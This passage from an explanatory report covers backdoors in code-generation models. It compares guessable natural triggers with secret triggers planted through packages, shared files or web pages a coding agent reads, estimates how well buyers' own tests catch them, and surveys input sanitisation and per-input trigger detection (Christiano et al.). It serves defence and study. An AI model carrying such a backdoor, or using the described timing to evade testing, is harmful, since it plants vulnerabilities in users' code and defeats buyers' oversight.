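A random password almost never appears in a developer's files by accident. Even if each of 10 million suggestions had 10,000 places where a 64-bit string could appear, the chance of even one accidental match would be about 1 in 180 million. To use a secret trigger, the attacker therefore has to get it into the model's input, for instance through a package that the victim installs, a file that a contractor shares, or a web page that a coding agent reads. The attackers that Schuster and colleagues consider can't reach those inputs, so they need a natural trigger.

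A natural trigger is one that the victim's own work already contains, such as an import of `ledgerkit`. It fires without further action by the attacker, but it is easy to guess. Choosing one of a company's 300 in-house modules gives about 8 bits of secrecy, a particular day in the next ten years about 12, and one of 50,000 public packages about 16. A buyer can try every entry on lists of that size. A random sample of the victim's ordinary work can also include the trigger.

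A backdoor with a natural trigger is easier to detect the more harm it does, as long as the test contexts resemble those in use. This doesn't hold for a secret trigger, because the attacker can wait until the test is over and then add as many triggered contexts as they like.

### What the buyer's own repositories can reveal

Suppose the buyer finds 5,000 places in its own code where a developer had to make a security choice, and has the model complete all of them. This covers every such place in the company's existing code, so it doesn't matter how rare the trigger is elsewhere. As before, the payload appears in 40% of triggered completions and the scanner catches 80% of payloads. At 5 cents per completion, one completion per place costs $250 and eight per place cost $2,000, excluding the cost of reviewing flagged completions.

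| Trigger | Triggered places in the test | Detection with one completion each | Detection with eight each |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ledgerkit`, imported in 40 of the files | 40 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| An old library that one file still imports | 1 | 32% | 95% |
| A password already in a package that the model reads for one task | 1 | 32% | 95% |
| A library that the company adopts next year | 0 | 0% | 0% |
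| A password that the attacker adds after the test | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Even in the first row, a single pass of the scanner would flag only about 13 payloads among several hundred ordinary mistakes. The buyer would still have to tell the payloads from the mistakes, for instance by editing the flagged contexts. The 32% and 95% figures assume that the one triggered file responds at the average rate, but many of CodeBreaker's files did not.

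In the third row, the length of the password makes no difference, because the attacker has already put the password in the buyer's files. But the test can reveal the backdoor only if the model also reads the package's source code and documentation, as it would in real work. At $2 per coding-agent session, one pass over all 5,000 places would cost $10,000.

Repeating the test whenever a package changes would help with the last two rows. The buyer needs to rerun only the tasks in which the model reads the new material, so this takes much less work than starting again.

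Another defence is to change the input before the model sees it. Kalavasis and colleagues note that a prompt could carry a hidden message in deliberate typos, for example, and that a second language model could correct them. They expect attackers to find messages that survive such corrections. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a similar defence for classifiers, which adds random noise to each input and averages the results. It works only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker changes the input. For code, the buyer could remove comments and reformat every file, which would also defeat the Yapf trigger. The model would then lose any useful information in the comments, and an attacker could move the secret into something the model needs, such as a function name.

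### Checking each input when it arrives

Once a secret trigger has reached the model as an input, the defender no longer has to guess it. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a defender who receives a model and one input and must decide whether that input is a trigger. In their game, the trigger is chosen at random, and the attacker then builds a model that behaves normally on nearly all other inputs.

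The defender can use the model's answers on ordinary inputs to learn what it normally does, predict its answer to a new input, and raise an alarm if the real answer differs. The trigger's rarity helps the defender, because the ordinary inputs are unlikely to include it. With unlimited computing power, this defence almost always succeeds if the backdoored model misbehaves on a share of inputs much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of that type can label in every possible way. Even if d were in the trillions, a trigger that required a 64-bit secret would be rare enough for the defence to work.

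But the exact method takes exponential time. With realistic computing power, the defence works for any type of model that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. It fails for general programs if the attacker can use indistinguishability obfuscation. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce obfuscation of this kind, but find it much more plausible that a trained network could be hard to interpret in a looser sense. They found a very fast check for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The check flags inputs that lead to an unusually long series of questions, and it doesn't need to run the model on any other input. They think finding similar checks for other kinds of model is a promising direction for research.
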